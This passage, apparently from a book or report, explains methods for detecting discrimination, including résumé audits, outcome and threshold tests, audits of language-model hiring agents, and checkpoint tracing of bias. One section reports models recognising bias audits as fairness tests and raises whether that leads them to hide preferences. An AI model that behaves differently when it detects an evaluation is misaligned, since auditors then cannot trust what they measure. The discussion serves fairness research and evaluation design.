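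### Adding information about the applicant

Extra information on a résumé can help separate taste from belief, as the second test score did in the earlier model. Bertrand and Mullainathan's stronger résumés provide a test of this kind. The racial gap was 2.3 points among weaker résumés and 4.1 points among stronger ones, which fits neither explanation well. Both predict a smaller gap among stronger résumés, because good credentials should have reassured employers who doubted the skills of the average Black applicant, and employers who disliked Black applicants should have lost more money by rejecting the better-qualified ones.

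The gap could also widen because employers think the same credential is a less reliable sign of skill in a Black applicant. Bertrand and Mullainathan doubt that this applies to credentials that are easy to verify, such as a software certificate.

However, the widening is weaker evidence than it seems. In Neumark's model with equal variances, a fixed penalty creates a larger percentage-point gap when callback rates are higher. A penalty that lowers a rate of 8.50 percent to 6.19, a gap of 2.3 points, would lower 10.79 percent to about 8.0, a gap of 2.8 points. With this many résumés, chance alone would also produce a change at least as large as the observed one about a quarter of the time.

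Added information can separate taste from belief only if it addresses what the decision-maker is unsure about. A landlord worried about unpaid rent learns more from a credit rating than from a list of hobbies, and Neumark and Rich describe housing experiments that varied both. The decision-maker must also read the information, believe it and interpret it the same way for both groups.

A gap that persists after employers receive more information is poor evidence of taste-based discrimination, because the information may have been too weak. If the gap nearly disappears, employers' beliefs are the more likely cause, unless the information made almost every applicant acceptable. Bohren and colleagues' online hiring experiment produced clearer evidence than a résumé study can because it also measured and corrected those beliefs.

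### Auditing a model

Language models are easier to audit than employers. An employer who received two identical résumés under different names would probably become suspicious, but researchers can show a model the same résumé under each name in separate conversations. They can also test résumés of every quality to see whether the gap between names changes direction from weak to strong candidates, which largely answers Heckman and Siegelman's objection.

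Repeating an identical request also measures the noise floor, which is how often the model changes its answer when the request stays the same. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (Young and Matthews, 2026) cites tests of a clinical agent that changed its decision in 8.7 percent of pairs of identical requests. The figure was 2.2 percent for decisions about intensive care and 17.9 percent for caution with controlled substances. If changing a patient's race altered 9 percent of such an agent's decisions, most of those changes would probably be noise.

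In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) gave models pairs of candidate profiles that differed only in the name and asked whether to call each candidate. OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo, released in 2023, gave different answers for the two candidates in 1,396 of 24,024 pairs. It chose the white name in 953 of these and the Black name in 443. Noise alone would have split them nearly evenly, so this is strong evidence that the names mattered, even though the model treated both candidates alike in 94 percent of pairs.

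Auditors lose secrecy when they test language models. The employers in Bertrand and Mullainathan's study had no reason to suspect an experiment, but language models' training data includes descriptions of similar experiments. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) asked models to rank four candidates whose applications were identical except for names suggesting four different races. The models ranked the candidates as tied every time. When the researchers later showed the models the request and asked what it was for, the models described it as a test of fairness or bias in 89 percent of cases.

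The models also declared a tie every time the applications differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood, and they labelled those requests fairness tests just as often. Otherwise identical applications are reason enough for a tie, so this version of the audit cannot show whether recognising a fairness test changed the models' behaviour, for example by leading them to hide a preference.

Vohra and Ravikiran therefore disguised the comparison by varying the candidates' qualifications, with each race appearing equally often at every level. When asked an open question about the purpose of the disguised requests, models described only 2 percent of them as fairness tests. When given a list of possible purposes, they chose fairness testing 70 percent of the time. They also chose it for 74 percent of disguised requests with no racial difference, so the list itself seems to have suggested the answer.

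### Why the audits of 2026 disagree

Vohra and Ravikiran made 40,726 requests to five recent models about hiring, lending and emergency medical care. The models rated applicants, made yes-or-no decisions or ranked four candidates. None of the 36 planned comparisons between groups remained significant after correction for multiple testing. Averaged over the models, the racial gap in shortlisting was 0.2 percentage points, and the data ruled out a gap larger than about half a point.

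The researchers planted artificial disparities in some of the medical rankings to check that their method could detect bias. When they planted a disparity of 0.50, they recovered 0.48, but they could not reliably detect one of 0.10 or less. Their failure to find a small bias in those rankings is therefore weak evidence that none exists.

Gao and colleagues tested 14 models on 24,024 Black-white pairs each. GPT-3.5-turbo favoured white names by 2.12 percentage points. Of the 13 newer models, nine favoured Black names by statistically significant margins of 0.37 to 3.01 points, most of them below 2, and four showed no clear difference. Knowledge at Wharton describes a separate audit of 11 models that also found slightly higher ratings for women and minorities.

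These results conflict less than they seem to. The largest gaps in Gao and colleagues' audit came from GPT-3.5-turbo and a small Llama model, whereas Vohra and Ravikiran tested only recent, mostly large models. Before correction, the models they tested also rated Black applicants 0.047 points higher on a five-point scale.

The number of different applications also matters, because a name can change a yes-or-no decision only when the model is close to switching its answer. Gao and colleagues used 6,006 job postings, so their pairs probably included many such cases. Vohra and Ravikiran varied the names on 12 applicant profiles for each kind of decision. If the model wasn't close to switching its answer on any of the 12, their yes-or-no test could miss a bias that affects other applicants.

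An audit's result can depend heavily on how it signals race. Törnberg (2026), in *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, tested the same 19 models with names and with dialect. The models rated a person as hireable 3.1 percentage points more often when the name was Black instead of white, but 30.5 points less often when a self-introduction was in African American English instead of standard American English. All 19 models favoured Black names and penalized the dialect.

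Törnberg kept the meaning of the two versions the same, but changing the dialect alters far more of the text than changing a name. A model might penalize any writing it classes as informal, whoever the writer seems to be. A third version in equally informal mainstream English would help distinguish a penalty for informality from one for dialect, though either would hurt applicants who write in African American English.

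Name audits of hiring can also miss other stereotypes. The models that rated people with Black names as more hireable also described them as self-disciplined 6 points less often. Törnberg suggests that developers have trained models to avoid the best-known form of hiring bias and overcorrected, while less visible associations remain.

Stating race directly does not reliably produce a gap either. Young and Matthews tested 17 models on pain treatment, either stating the patient's race or suggesting it with a name. In their larger study, none of the 1,386 comparisons was statistically significant after correction. The choice of model and settings mattered far more. Depending on that choice, the same white male patient received the high opioid dose in 6 to 93 percent of responses.

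By contrast, *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (Kitahara and Yamaguchi, 2026) found large effects in six small models given explicit racial labels. Phrases such as "seamless cultural fit" in job postings lowered the scores of non-white candidates. Model size, the task and the wording of the postings could each help explain why the two studies' results differ.

Vohra and Ravikiran argue that audit results depend more on the audit's design than on demographic bias, but their evidence is mixed. Being listed first helped a candidate about twice as much as belonging to the most favoured group, though the difference between those two effects could be due to chance. Rewording the instructions at first seemed to reverse a racial gap, but the wording had almost no effect once the researchers corrected for the groups having received different applications. Törnberg's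 comparison of names and dialect is better evidence that a model can pass one audit and fail another.

The change between older and newer models also suggests where the gaps came from. Gao and colleagues propose that GPT-3.5-turbo reproduced a preference for white names from its training text, and that later training gave newer models the opposite preference. If that later training used rewards, a model could have learned its preference for Black names and inherited its penalty for dialect. But only one of the 14 models dates from 2023, and models changed in many ways after that. Developers may also have taught the newer preference with written examples instead of rewards, which would make it inherited too.

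### Why a fresh model can pass

In all these audits, a model answers without seeing the results of its earlier choices. The audits can detect a bias already stored in the model's weights, including one it learned from reward during training, but not one that will form during use, when a company lets the model make hundreds of decisions and tells it the results.

If the simple hiring agent from the previous section breaks ties at random, an audit before its first hire will find no bias, even though the agent will probably go on to hire from only one group. Similarly, the language models in Wu and colleagues' study sorted invented groups strongly only after they received feedback.

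Averaging audit results across many copies of an agent that have already been in use can also hide the problem. If half the copies come to favour A and half B, the average gap is zero, although nearly every company that uses the agent discriminates. An auditor has to measure how strongly each copy favours either group.

### An audit with controlled histories

A better audit would give the agent a record of past hires and their results, then present two matched finalists. The auditor would write the records so that they differ between tests in a known way.

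| History before the test | What a preference for A would suggest |
| --- | --- |
| None | A bias that the model brought with it |
| Equal numbers hired, with equal success | A bias that the results do not support |
| Early B hires fail and early A hires succeed | A response to results, perhaps added to an existing bias |
| The same history with A and B exchanged | An existing bias strong enough to outweigh the results |
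| Mostly A hires, with no results shown | A habit of repeating earlier choices |

Let G be the percentage of tests in which the agent picks A minus the percentage in which it picks B. If G is G₁ after B's bad luck and G₂ after the exchanged history, then

response to results = (G₁ − G₂) / 2

bias toward A that remains = (G₁ + G₂) / 2

Suppose G is 4 with no history, G₁ is 60 and G₂ is −40. The response to results is half the difference between G₁ and G₂, or 50 points, and the remaining bias is their average, or 10 points. Because the remaining bias is larger than the original 4 points, the agent would be reacting more strongly to B's failures than to A's. An inherited stereotype could cause this by making bad results from B seem more convincing. An audit with no history would show only the original 4 points.

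The auditor should swap the order of the finalists, use several names for each group, and repeat each test to measure noise. Some tests should also add a strong reference for the B finalist. This should reduce the agent's preference for A if the agent has formed a low estimate of B workers, but may change nothing if it is following a fixed rule.

Prepared histories can be used to test how an agent responds to lopsided evidence, but not whether its own choices would produce such evidence. In a second part of the audit, each copy of the agent would make its own first forty hires, with success equally likely for both groups, before seeing the matched finalists. Testing each copy twice would separate a lasting preference from noise. With a thousand copies, the hires alone would take 40,000 requests, about as many as Vohra and Ravikiran made in total. An agent that learns by changing its weights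 would have to be trained separately for each history, which would take much more computation.

Researchers have carried out parts of this design. In *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk*, Kearney, Binns and Gal (2025) controlled the context by placing real conversations between people and chatbots before questions about medicine, law, pay and other subjects. Two models answered differently depending on the ethnicity and gender of the person in the conversation, in some subjects on more than half the questions. But people from different groups may also have discussed different things, and the conversations contained no record of past decisions and rewards.

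Wu and colleagues' hiring game comes closer to a full audit, because the models saw the results of earlier hires and then chose among applicants who differed only in their group. However, each model's own hires determined the history it saw, so the researchers could not test whether swapping the groups in that history would change its choices. It is unclear whether anyone has run the full audit.

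## Outcome tests

An outcome test compares how well accepted applicants from each group turn out, using real applicants rather than the invented ones in an audit. Becker argued that a prejudiced decision-maker "must act as if he were willing to pay something" to discriminate, and outcomes can reveal what he gives up. If a bank holds Black applicants to a higher standard than white ones, it turns away Black applicants who would have been profitable. The Black applicants it accepts should then repay more reliably than the white ones.

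Becker's test measures only whether the loans were repaid. It therefore avoids a problem with benchmark tests, which compare acceptance rates even though applicants may differ in ways the analyst cannot see.

### Why averages mislead

Becker's argument is about marginal cases, the people the decision-maker was barely willing to accept. Records rarely show who these people were, so analysts often compare average outcomes for everyone accepted.

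*A simple, statistically robust test of discrimination* (Gaebler and Goel, 2025) gives the example of a bank that lends to anyone with at least a 50 percent chance of repaying, regardless of group. Borrowers in the blue group repay 71 percent of the time and those in the red group 64 percent, because more of the blue applicants are far above the threshold. Comparing these averages would suggest that the bank holds blue applicants to a higher standard, although the threshold is the same for both groups.

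Economists call this the problem of inframarginality. *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination* (Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2016) gives a starker hypothetical case. White drivers have either a 1 percent or a 75 percent chance of carrying contraband, and Black drivers have either a 1 percent or a 50 percent chance. Police who search everyone with at least a 10 percent chance find contraband in 75 percent of their searches of white drivers and 50 percent of their searches of Black drivers. The gap looks like prejudice against Black drivers even though the police applied the same threshold to both groups.

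### Getting from the average to the margin

An early reply, *Racial Bias in Motor Vehicle Searches* (Knowles, Persico and Todd, 1999), presents a model in which the average and the margin coincide. Drivers weigh the benefit of carrying drugs against the risk of a search, and officers weigh the chance of a find against the effort of searching. If one kind of driver carried drugs more often than others, officers would search that kind more, and some of those drivers would stop carrying. This continues until all the drivers whom officers search are equally likely to have drugs. None of them is then far above the bar for a search, so the hit rate (the share of searches that find something) equals the bar.

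Knowles and colleagues applied the test to 1,582 searches in Maryland, 63 percent of which involved Black drivers. Officers found drugs on 34 percent of the Black drivers they searched, 32 percent of the white drivers and 11 percent of the Hispanic drivers. The difference between Black and white drivers could easily have arisen by chance, so the data were consistent with no prejudice against Black drivers. By the same reasoning, officers seem to have searched Hispanic drivers on weaker grounds. In the journal version, Knowles, Persico and Todd (2001) add a caveat about which kinds of finds police value.

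Critics objected that the model requires all drivers to know their chance of being searched. The model is even harder to apply to hiring, because it would require strong applicants to become weaker until every applicant exactly met the hiring standard, which doesn't happen.

Simoiu and colleagues estimate the bar instead. In their threshold test, an officer judges that a driver has probability p of carrying contraband and searches if p is at least t, the bar for that driver's race. The values of p for each race follow a beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1 that depends on two numbers, one for the average and one for how alike the drivers are. The share of drivers above t is the search rate, and their average p is the hit rate. Two very different situations can produce the same rates:

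| Drivers | Search rate | Hit rate | Bar, if officers are harsher on red drivers | Bar, if officers are harsher on blue drivers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Red | 71% | 39% | 30% | 30% |
| Blue | 64% | 44% | 35% | 25% |

In the last column, officers can tell guilty from innocent more easily among blue drivers. Blue drivers' probabilities of guilt are therefore more spread out, and their hit rate is higher even though officers apply a lower search threshold to them.

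Each group has two observed rates but three unknowns: the average, the spread and the bar. The threshold test addresses this by using data from many police departments. It assumes that race and department contribute separately to the average and the spread, so the analyst need not estimate new values for every combination. With 100 departments and three races, there are 504 unknowns and 600 observed rates. A company with one hiring agent and two groups has six unknowns and four rates, with no data from other departments to add.

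*Fast Threshold Tests for Detecting Discrimination* (2017) explains that the method is attractive because the analyst need not know what the officer saw, since the curve already includes its effect. Simoiu and colleagues applied the method to 4.5 million stops in North Carolina and found that inframarginality did make the ordinary outcome test misleading in practice. Pierson and colleagues later used it state by state in *A large-scale analysis of racial disparities in police stops* (2017). Gaebler and Goel object that the results are sensitive to the exact shape assumed for the curves.

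Marginal outcome tests directly measure outcomes for people right at the decision threshold. Arnold, Dobbie and Yang did this in 2018 with American bail judges, who are assigned cases more or less at random. Suppose a strict judge releases 60 of every 100 Black defendants, and 12 of them miss court or commit a crime. A lenient judge releases 70, and 16 of them do. The ten extra releases add four failures, so the failure rate at the margin is 40 percent, while the lenient judge's average is only 23 percent. If the same calculation for white defendants gives 50 percent, the judges tolerate more risk from white defendants.

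This works only if the lenient judge would release everyone the strict judge would, plus some more. Judges who differ in skill will rank defendants differently, so each may release some defendants the other would detain, and the difference of ten then reflects a mixture of both groups. If a company's hiring agent scores applicants, the company can avoid this problem by slightly lowering the cutoff score, which doesn't change how the agent ranks them.

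### Combining two imperfect tests

Gaebler and Goel return to the simple averages but combine two of them. Their test indicates discrimination against a group only if the group has both a lower acceptance rate and a higher success rate. In their lending example, the blue group repays more often but also gets loans more often, so the test correctly does not indicate discrimination.

Their theorem gives a condition under which agreement is enough. Let R be a person's true chance of success given everything the decision-maker knows, and let t₀ and t₁ be the lowest values of R at which the decision-maker accepts people from groups 0 and 1. Suppose that, as R rises, group 1's share of the people at that level either always rises or always falls. If group 1 then has a lower acceptance rate and a higher success rate among those accepted, t₁ must be greater than t₀.

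To see why, suppose t₁ were no higher than t₀. By assumption, one group is stronger throughout the range. If that were group 1, its acceptance rate would be at least as high as group 0's, but it is lower. If it were group 0, group 1's success rate would be no higher than group 0's, but it is higher. Both cases lead to a contradiction, so t₁ must be higher than t₀.

The assumption tends to hold when decision-makers find both groups about equally hard to judge. It fails in the last column of the table above, where blue drivers are much easier to judge. There the combined test would report discrimination against red drivers, even though they face the higher search threshold and so are the favoured group. This is a concern for hiring because Aigner and Cain thought a less reliable test for one group was the realistic case.

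Gaebler and Goel checked the assumption against data on loans, bail, police searches and law school admissions, and it held approximately in all four. In simulations based on those data, the combined test's conclusive results were nearly always correct, while the ordinary outcome test often indicated discrimination against the group that was actually favoured.

They then applied it to 2.8 million stops by 56 California police agencies in 2022. The combined test indicated discrimination against Black people in searches by 33 agencies and against Hispanic people in searches by 32. Almost all the other results were inconclusive. The ordinary outcome test suggested that about a third of the agencies discriminated against white people relative to Black people, which conflicts with most earlier research.

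An agency may be discriminating even when the result is inconclusive. When the groups' underlying rates differ a lot, the stronger group will usually have both the higher acceptance rate and the higher success rate, and the test can miss moderate discrimination against either group. The test can show which group is discriminated against, but not how much, and it cannot distinguish a deliberate double standard from an underestimate of one group's chances.

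### What a gap at the margin proves

Hull (2021), in *What Marginal Outcome Tests Can Tell Us About Racially Biased Decision-Making*, works out what one could conclude if the outcomes at the margin were known. He assumes only that the decision-maker ranks people in some way and accepts those on one side of a cutoff. The marginal gap, in terms of hiring, is

gap = success rate of B applicants at the cutoff − success rate of A applicants at the cutoff

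Hull calls the decisions accurate statistical discrimination if they could have come from applying the same threshold to everyone, using correct predictions of the outcome based on group membership and any other information. His first proposition is that a decision-maker who predicts correctly but applies different thresholds to different groups will produce a gap. His second is that any gap rules out accurate statistical discrimination. Both follow from the definition of a correct prediction, under which 60 percent of applicants with a predicted 60 percent chance of success do succeed, whichever group they come from.

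Like the hiring bars discussed earlier, the gap does not show whether an employer's decisions come from taste or false belief. An employer who underestimates every B applicant by ten points makes the same decisions as one who knowingly demands ten more points from B applicants.

Hull's third proposition uses more of the data. If an employer predicts correctly, each new batch of hires should do worse than the last as the employer lowers its hiring standard. Conversely, if success falls steadily in both groups, some set of correct predictions could explain the decisions, perhaps with a different standard for each group.

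| Success of new hires as the bar falls | No gap at the margin | Gap at the margin |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Falls steadily in both groups | Accurate statistical discrimination | Taste, with correct beliefs |
| Does not fall steadily | False beliefs, or a different goal | False beliefs, or a different goal |

These labels describe what the decisions are consistent with, not what the decision-maker was thinking. The employer who underestimates every B applicant by ten points would therefore appear at the top right, under taste.

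The slope matters because a decision-maker can pass the marginal test while treating groups very unequally. Feigenberg and Miller (2020), in *Racial Disparities in Motor Vehicle Searches Cannot Be Justified by Efficiency*, studied Texas highway patrol troopers, who searched Black and Hispanic drivers more often than white drivers, although those searches were no more likely to find contraband. According to Hull's account of the study, a typical trooper in effect chose at random among drivers who looked similar on paper, but searched minorities at a higher rate. Marginal searches therefore found contraband as often as average ones, with no gap between groups. But the success rate did not fall as troopers searched more, which is a sign that they were not acting on good predictions.

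### The objection from other goals

Canay, Mogstad and Mountjoy (2020), in *On the Use of Outcome Tests for Detecting Bias in Decision Making*, argue that outcome tests can mislead even with perfect knowledge of the margin. A bail judge may accept more risk from a defendant who, if detained, would lose a job or leave children without care. The level of risk the judge accepts then depends on personal circumstances and possibly also on race.

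The same thing can happen in hiring. Suppose a company requires a 55 percent chance of success from people who can start at once and 65 percent from everyone else, whatever their group. If four in five of the marginal A applicants can start at once, but only one in five of the marginal B applicants can, the success rate at the margin will be 57 percent for A and 63 percent for B. The six-point gap suggests that the company holds B applicants to a higher standard, but it applies the same two thresholds to both groups.

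Canay and colleagues prove that when the bar can vary in this way, the gap may be positive, negative or zero whether or not the judge is biased. If the bar depends only on the judge and the defendant's race, the gap equals the difference between the bars. Even then, the gap may reflect the judge's taste, a prediction error or some other downside the judge takes into account.

Hull answers that Canay and colleagues' conclusion depends on what information the analyst assumes the judge has. A judge might overlook part of the file, predict correctly from the rest, and apply the same threshold to everyone. Relative to the complete file, her threshold seems to vary from case to case, so Canay and colleagues would call the test uninformative about her. She passes Hull's version of the test, which seems right because her beliefs are accurate given the information she uses and she holds everyone to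 the same standard.

The two sides agree on more than they seem to. In the hiring example, Hull would correctly conclude that the company isn't simply maximizing success, since it also values a quick start. Whether that counts as bias depends on the definition. In practice, an outcome test should measure the outcome the decision-maker is pursuing. If a quick start is worth an extra 0.10 to the company, every marginal applicant is worth 0.65, and the gap disappears. The developer of an agent trained on reward can often write down its full list of goals, which nobody can do for a human judge.

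### When the outcome is the agent's own reward

Hull shows that when an algorithm accepts everyone beyond a certain score, the marginal test checks calibration at that cutoff, meaning whether people with that score do equally well in each group. He doesn't consider agents trained on reward. The argument from here to the end of the two-outcome example is a deduction from his propositions, not a published result.

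An outcome test can use the agent's own reward as the outcome. An agent that predicts reward correctly and hires whenever the expected reward is high enough will get the same average reward from marginal A and B hires, so it will pass the test however few B applicants it hires. A pass therefore suggests that the discrimination increases the agent's reward. If marginal B hires yield more reward than marginal A hires, the agent is rejecting B applicants who would have yielded more than some of the A applicants it accepts. A reward-maximizer would do that only by mistake, so the likely causes are a preference copied from old data or a false belief that the agent explored too little to correct.

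An agent can also pass because its discrimination doesn't reduce its reward. An agent that copied the recruiters' preference for A, but uses it only to choose between equally good finalists, loses no reward and shows no gap. The Texas troopers passed for a similar reason. Checking whether success falls as the bar falls would expose an agent that chooses haphazardly, but not one that only breaks ties. To detect the second kind, the company would have to change the payoffs slightly and see whether the agent's choices change.

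The argument also applies only to an agent that maximizes the reward from each hire separately. An agent that explores will accept some B applicants with poor immediate prospects in order to learn from the results, and the low reward from these hires will look like favouritism towards B. *Outcome Tests for Policies* (Lee, Pai and Vohra, 2021) identifies another exception. If people decide whether to train for a job after seeing the hiring standard, the best policy takes their reaction into account. When the groups react differently, the best standards will generally leave unequal outcomes at the margin, even if the decision-maker is indifferent to group membership. An agent that maximizes reward over many years could fail the ordinary test for this reason.

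### Comparing two outcomes

If the reward reflects customers' dislike of group B, an outcome test that uses only reward cannot detect this bias, because an agent that correctly predicts the dislike is optimizing accurately. A test that also measures a second outcome, which customers do not influence, can detect it.

Suppose a hire who does good work earns the agent 1, a bad hire earns 0, and leaving the job open is worth 0.60. Customers' dislike takes 0.10 off the reward for every hire from group B. The agent will require a 0.60 chance of good work from an A applicant and 0.70 from a B applicant. At the margin, both are worth 0.60 in reward, so the gap is zero. In good work, the gap is 0.10. Other sources leave a different pair of gaps:

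| Source of the difference | Bar for A | Bar for B | Gap in good work | Gap in reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accurate statistical discrimination | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 | 0 |
| Taste carried by the reward | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Copied preference or false belief | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Customers' dislike and a copied preference | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.15 | 0.05 |

The bars are true chances of good work, which can differ from the agent's estimates. In the third row, the agent's estimates might put the bar at 0.60 for everyone. The gap in reward measures the agent's mistake, and subtracting it from the gap in good work leaves the part that comes from the reward. In the last row, that part is 0.15 − 0.05 = 0.10, and it comes from the customers.

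The measure of good work must not come from the customers, or their dislike will affect both columns. A manager's assessment would be little better if the manager reads the ratings first. The reward might also be lower for B hires for reasons unrelated to dislike. If B workers live further away and the company deducts their travel costs, the numbers in the second row would look the same. The company can check by removing one component at a time from the recorded reward and seeing which removal closes the difference between the two gaps.

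This comparison doesn't separate the two causes in the third row. That still requires giving the agent better evidence about B.

### Agents that never accept a group

All these tests need outcomes for people near the bar in both groups, but companies see outcomes only for the people they accept. Computer scientists call this the selective labels problem. Hull's analysis assumes that the decision-maker accepts some members of each group and rejects others. The agent that stopped hiring from group B after three unlucky hires has no marginal B hires, so an outcome test is impossible in the case where lack of exploration has done the most damage.

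Hull describes an ideal experiment in which a researcher gets the decision-maker to accept slightly more people from a random part of each group. A company can do this with an agent by accepting a small random share of the applicants the agent would have rejected. If the best of the B applicants then do good work 70 percent of the time, and marginal A hires do so 60 percent of the time, the agent has been passing over better workers.

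The main difficulty is getting a large enough sample. For a gap of 0.10 to be twice its standard error, the company needs about 180 marginal hires from each group. For a four-in-five chance of detecting the gap, it needs about 350 from each. At one vacancy a week, collecting even the smaller sample would take almost seven years. Lenders and large job platforms can collect that many results quickly, but most employers cannot.

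Random acceptances are more informative when they are concentrated on people just below the bar, but this relies on the agent's ranking. An agent that copied a strong preference against B might rank excellent B applicants far down the list, so some acceptances should be drawn from the whole ranking. These extra hires are also exploration and could correct the agent's belief during the test, so the company should keep the results out of the agent's training until it has finished measuring.

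Independent data can sometimes replace the missing outcomes. In *Outcome Tests and Screening Errors*, Low and Pistaferri (2025) study American disability benefits, which examiners deny to women more often than to men. They argue that outcome tests can miss taste-based discrimination in this setting even if men and women are equally likely to be disabled, because a stricter standard changes the mix of mistaken denials and mistaken awards. They instead predict who is truly disabled from people's survey reports of their own work limitations and detailed data on what examiners knew. Comparing men and women with the same predicted limitation, they find strong evidence of taste-based discrimination against women. For a hiring agent, a paid trial task given to all applicants could serve the same purpose if it predicts performance equally well in both groups.

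### Ranked lists

Many systems rank people and leave the final choice to someone else. Roth, Saint-Jacques and Yu (2021), in *An Outcome Test of Discrimination for Ranked Lists*, adapt Becker's test to them. Suppose the aim is to put people with better outcomes nearer the top. If Y is the outcome, then for any two positions with a above b, an unbiased ranking must satisfy

average of (Y at position a − Y at position b) ≥ 0

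for every arrangement of groups in the list. If the women in fourth place do worse on average than the men directly below them in fifth, swapping the two whenever that pattern occurs would improve the ranking.

Roth and colleagues prove that an auditor who sees only outcomes, groups and positions cannot test anything beyond these inequalities. A small penalty against one group may escape detection, because the person in fourth place is usually better than the person in fifth by more than the penalty. Longer lists help, since people next to each other in them tend to be closer in quality. Position can also affect the outcome, as when people click on whatever is at the top, and the auditor must correct for that.

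Researchers tried the outcome test on InstaJobs, a LinkedIn algorithm that decided whom to notify about a job. For each of about 193,000 jobs, they ranked up to 11 notified candidates by the algorithm's score and compared the outcomes of candidates in adjacent positions. At all ten positions where a woman could rank directly above a man, the lower-ranked men had better outcomes on average, and eight of the differences were statistically significant. Men ranked directly above women also had better outcomes than those women. The algorithm was therefore ranking men too low for the outcome it was supposed to predict. The researchers also checked the scores directly and found that men had better outcomes than women with the same score.

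Roth and colleagues point out that an algorithm can behave this way without animus. It will act as if it were penalizing a group if its training data understate that group's outcomes, which is one form of inherited data bias. The outcome in this study combined whether a candidate applied with whether a recruiter paid attention to the application. If recruiters preferred men, part of men's measured advantage would reflect that preference, and an algorithm that ranked men higher to match it would pass the outcome test. Detecting this would require a measure of how well people did the job.

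### Can the disparity be reduced without losing accuracy?

A regulator may care more about whether a fairer alternative exists than about an agent's bar. Under American law, a company can sometimes defend a policy that harms one group more than another by showing that it serves a legitimate business need, but the defence fails if a less discriminatory policy would serve that need equally well. *Testing the Fairness-Accuracy Improvability of Algorithms* (Auerbach, Liang and colleagues, 2025) provides a statistical test for whether such an alternative exists.

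The analyst chooses a measure of accuracy and a measure of fairness, then randomly splits the data in half. The analyst uses one half to build a rival algorithm and the other to test whether the rival is more accurate for both groups and has a smaller disparity between them. All three improvements must be statistically significant. Because a single split could favor the rival by chance, the analyst repeats the procedure and compares the median p-value with half the usual cutoff.

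Auerbach and colleagues applied this to an algorithm that a hospital used to enrol the riskiest 3 percent of patients in a programme of extra care. The data covered 48,784 patients, of whom 5,582 were Black and the rest white. They measured accuracy by how many chronic illnesses the enrolled patients in each group had the following year, and unfairness by the difference between the groups. Averaged over their seven splits, the results were:

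| Algorithm | Illnesses per enrolled Black patient | Illnesses per enrolled white patient | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The hospital's | 6.5 | 5.1 | 1.4 |
| Rival (random forest) | 7.6 | 7.4 | 0.25 |

The median p-value was 0.0001. The tests supported reducing the disparity by up to 64 percent with no loss of accuracy for either group.

The hospital's row resembles a simple outcome test because Black patients seem to have needed to be sicker to get into the programme. The inframarginality objection applies, since the row compares averages. The rival's row is stronger evidence because it shows that the programme could have reached sicker patients in both groups with the same number of places. The data also included later illness for patients the hospital did not enrol, so the selective labels problem did not arise. To run this test on a hiring agent, a company would first have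 to obtain outcomes for rejected applicants.

When Auerbach and colleagues measured accuracy by the cost of patients' care, they could no longer establish that a fairer algorithm would be at least as accurate. The hospital's algorithm had been built to predict cost, so this is a real case like the hiring example with two outcomes. The algorithm had a great deal of room for improvement when judged by illness, but no demonstrable room when judged by the target its developers gave it. This suggests that the choice of target was the source of much of the disparity, although failing to find a better algorithm is weaker evidence than finding one. It is not evidence that anyone disliked Black patients, since cost will understate need wherever a group receives less care for the same illness.

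## Retraining the agent and looking inside it

Audits and outcome tests study an agent from the outside, much as economists study an employer. A company that owns its agent can also load an old copy, retrain it with a different reward, overwrite its estimates, and examine the numbers its network computes before reaching a decision. For example, it can restart the agent's learning in a world where group B does better, which is impossible with a human recruiter.

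### Before and after reward training

Developers save copies of a model's weights, called checkpoints, during training. Running the same audit on each checkpoint shows when a bias appears. A bias copied from the data should be present before the agent first earns reward, while one learned from reward should appear only afterwards.

Many language models are trained in four stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word in a vast amount of text. In supervised fine-tuning, it imitates example answers. In preference training, it learns from pairs of answers which kind people or other models prefer. Finally, in reinforcement learning, it receives reward for its own answers, often to problems that software can check. The first two stages are imitation. Preference training falls between imitation and reinforcement learning, because the model often learns from comparisons of answers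 it did not write.

Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026), in *Monocultural Biases*, made this comparison for hiring. They asked ten models, each in a pretrained and a finished version, which of two applicants to interview, and varied one applicant's name and graduation year. On average, pretrained models chose that applicant 2.1 percentage points less often when the graduation year implied an age of 45 or more instead of 35 or less. Later training added 3.6 points to this penalty, and it grew in eight of the ten models. For one of them, OLMo from the Allen Institute for AI, checkpoints are public for every stage:

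| After this stage | Effect of being older (points) | Effect of a Black name (points) | Effect of a female name (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pretraining | −5.1 | +2.0 | +2.6 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | −10.1 | −0.4 | +2.6 |
| Preference training | −9.4 | −0.2 | +2.3 |
| Reinforcement learning | −9.3 | −0.1 | +2.4 |

The age penalty doubled when the model was trained to imitate example answers and barely changed when it was trained with rewards. The penalty therefore looks inherited, about half from the pretraining text and half from the example answers.

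Another possible reason the age penalty doubled is that fine-tuning made OLMo's choices less random. A model that chooses almost at random can't penalize anybody much. Fine-tuning also made OLMo respond more strongly to qualifications. The effect of having the right skills rose by half, and the effect of a matching job title more than doubled. But the preference for women stayed at 2.6 points, and if less random choices were the reason, it should have grown too.

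The last row is also weak evidence about reward training in general. Rewards for answers that software can check gave OLMo little reason to learn anything about applicants' ages, whereas rewards based on hiring results might have. *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* (2026) shows how much a stage's content matters. A preference for harmless options jumped during preference training in one version of OLMo, but not in another that went through the same stages. The first version learned from comparisons of chat replies, and the second from comparisons of reasoning on problems.

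In *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied more than 780 checkpoints from several model families. They used pairs of sentences, such as one that calls Italians lazy and one that calls them diligent, and measured the share of pairs in which a model assigned a higher probability to the stereotyped sentence. In a small OLMo 2 model, this share rose most steeply in the first 7 percent of pretraining and then stayed roughly level through all later stages.

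Yahia and colleagues also counted words in samples of the pretraining text. The more often a group and its stereotyped trait appeared together, the more strongly the model tended to favour that stereotype. This correlation was absent before training and consistently significant from step 2,000 onward. It is better evidence of copying than timing alone because it connects the bias to particular data.

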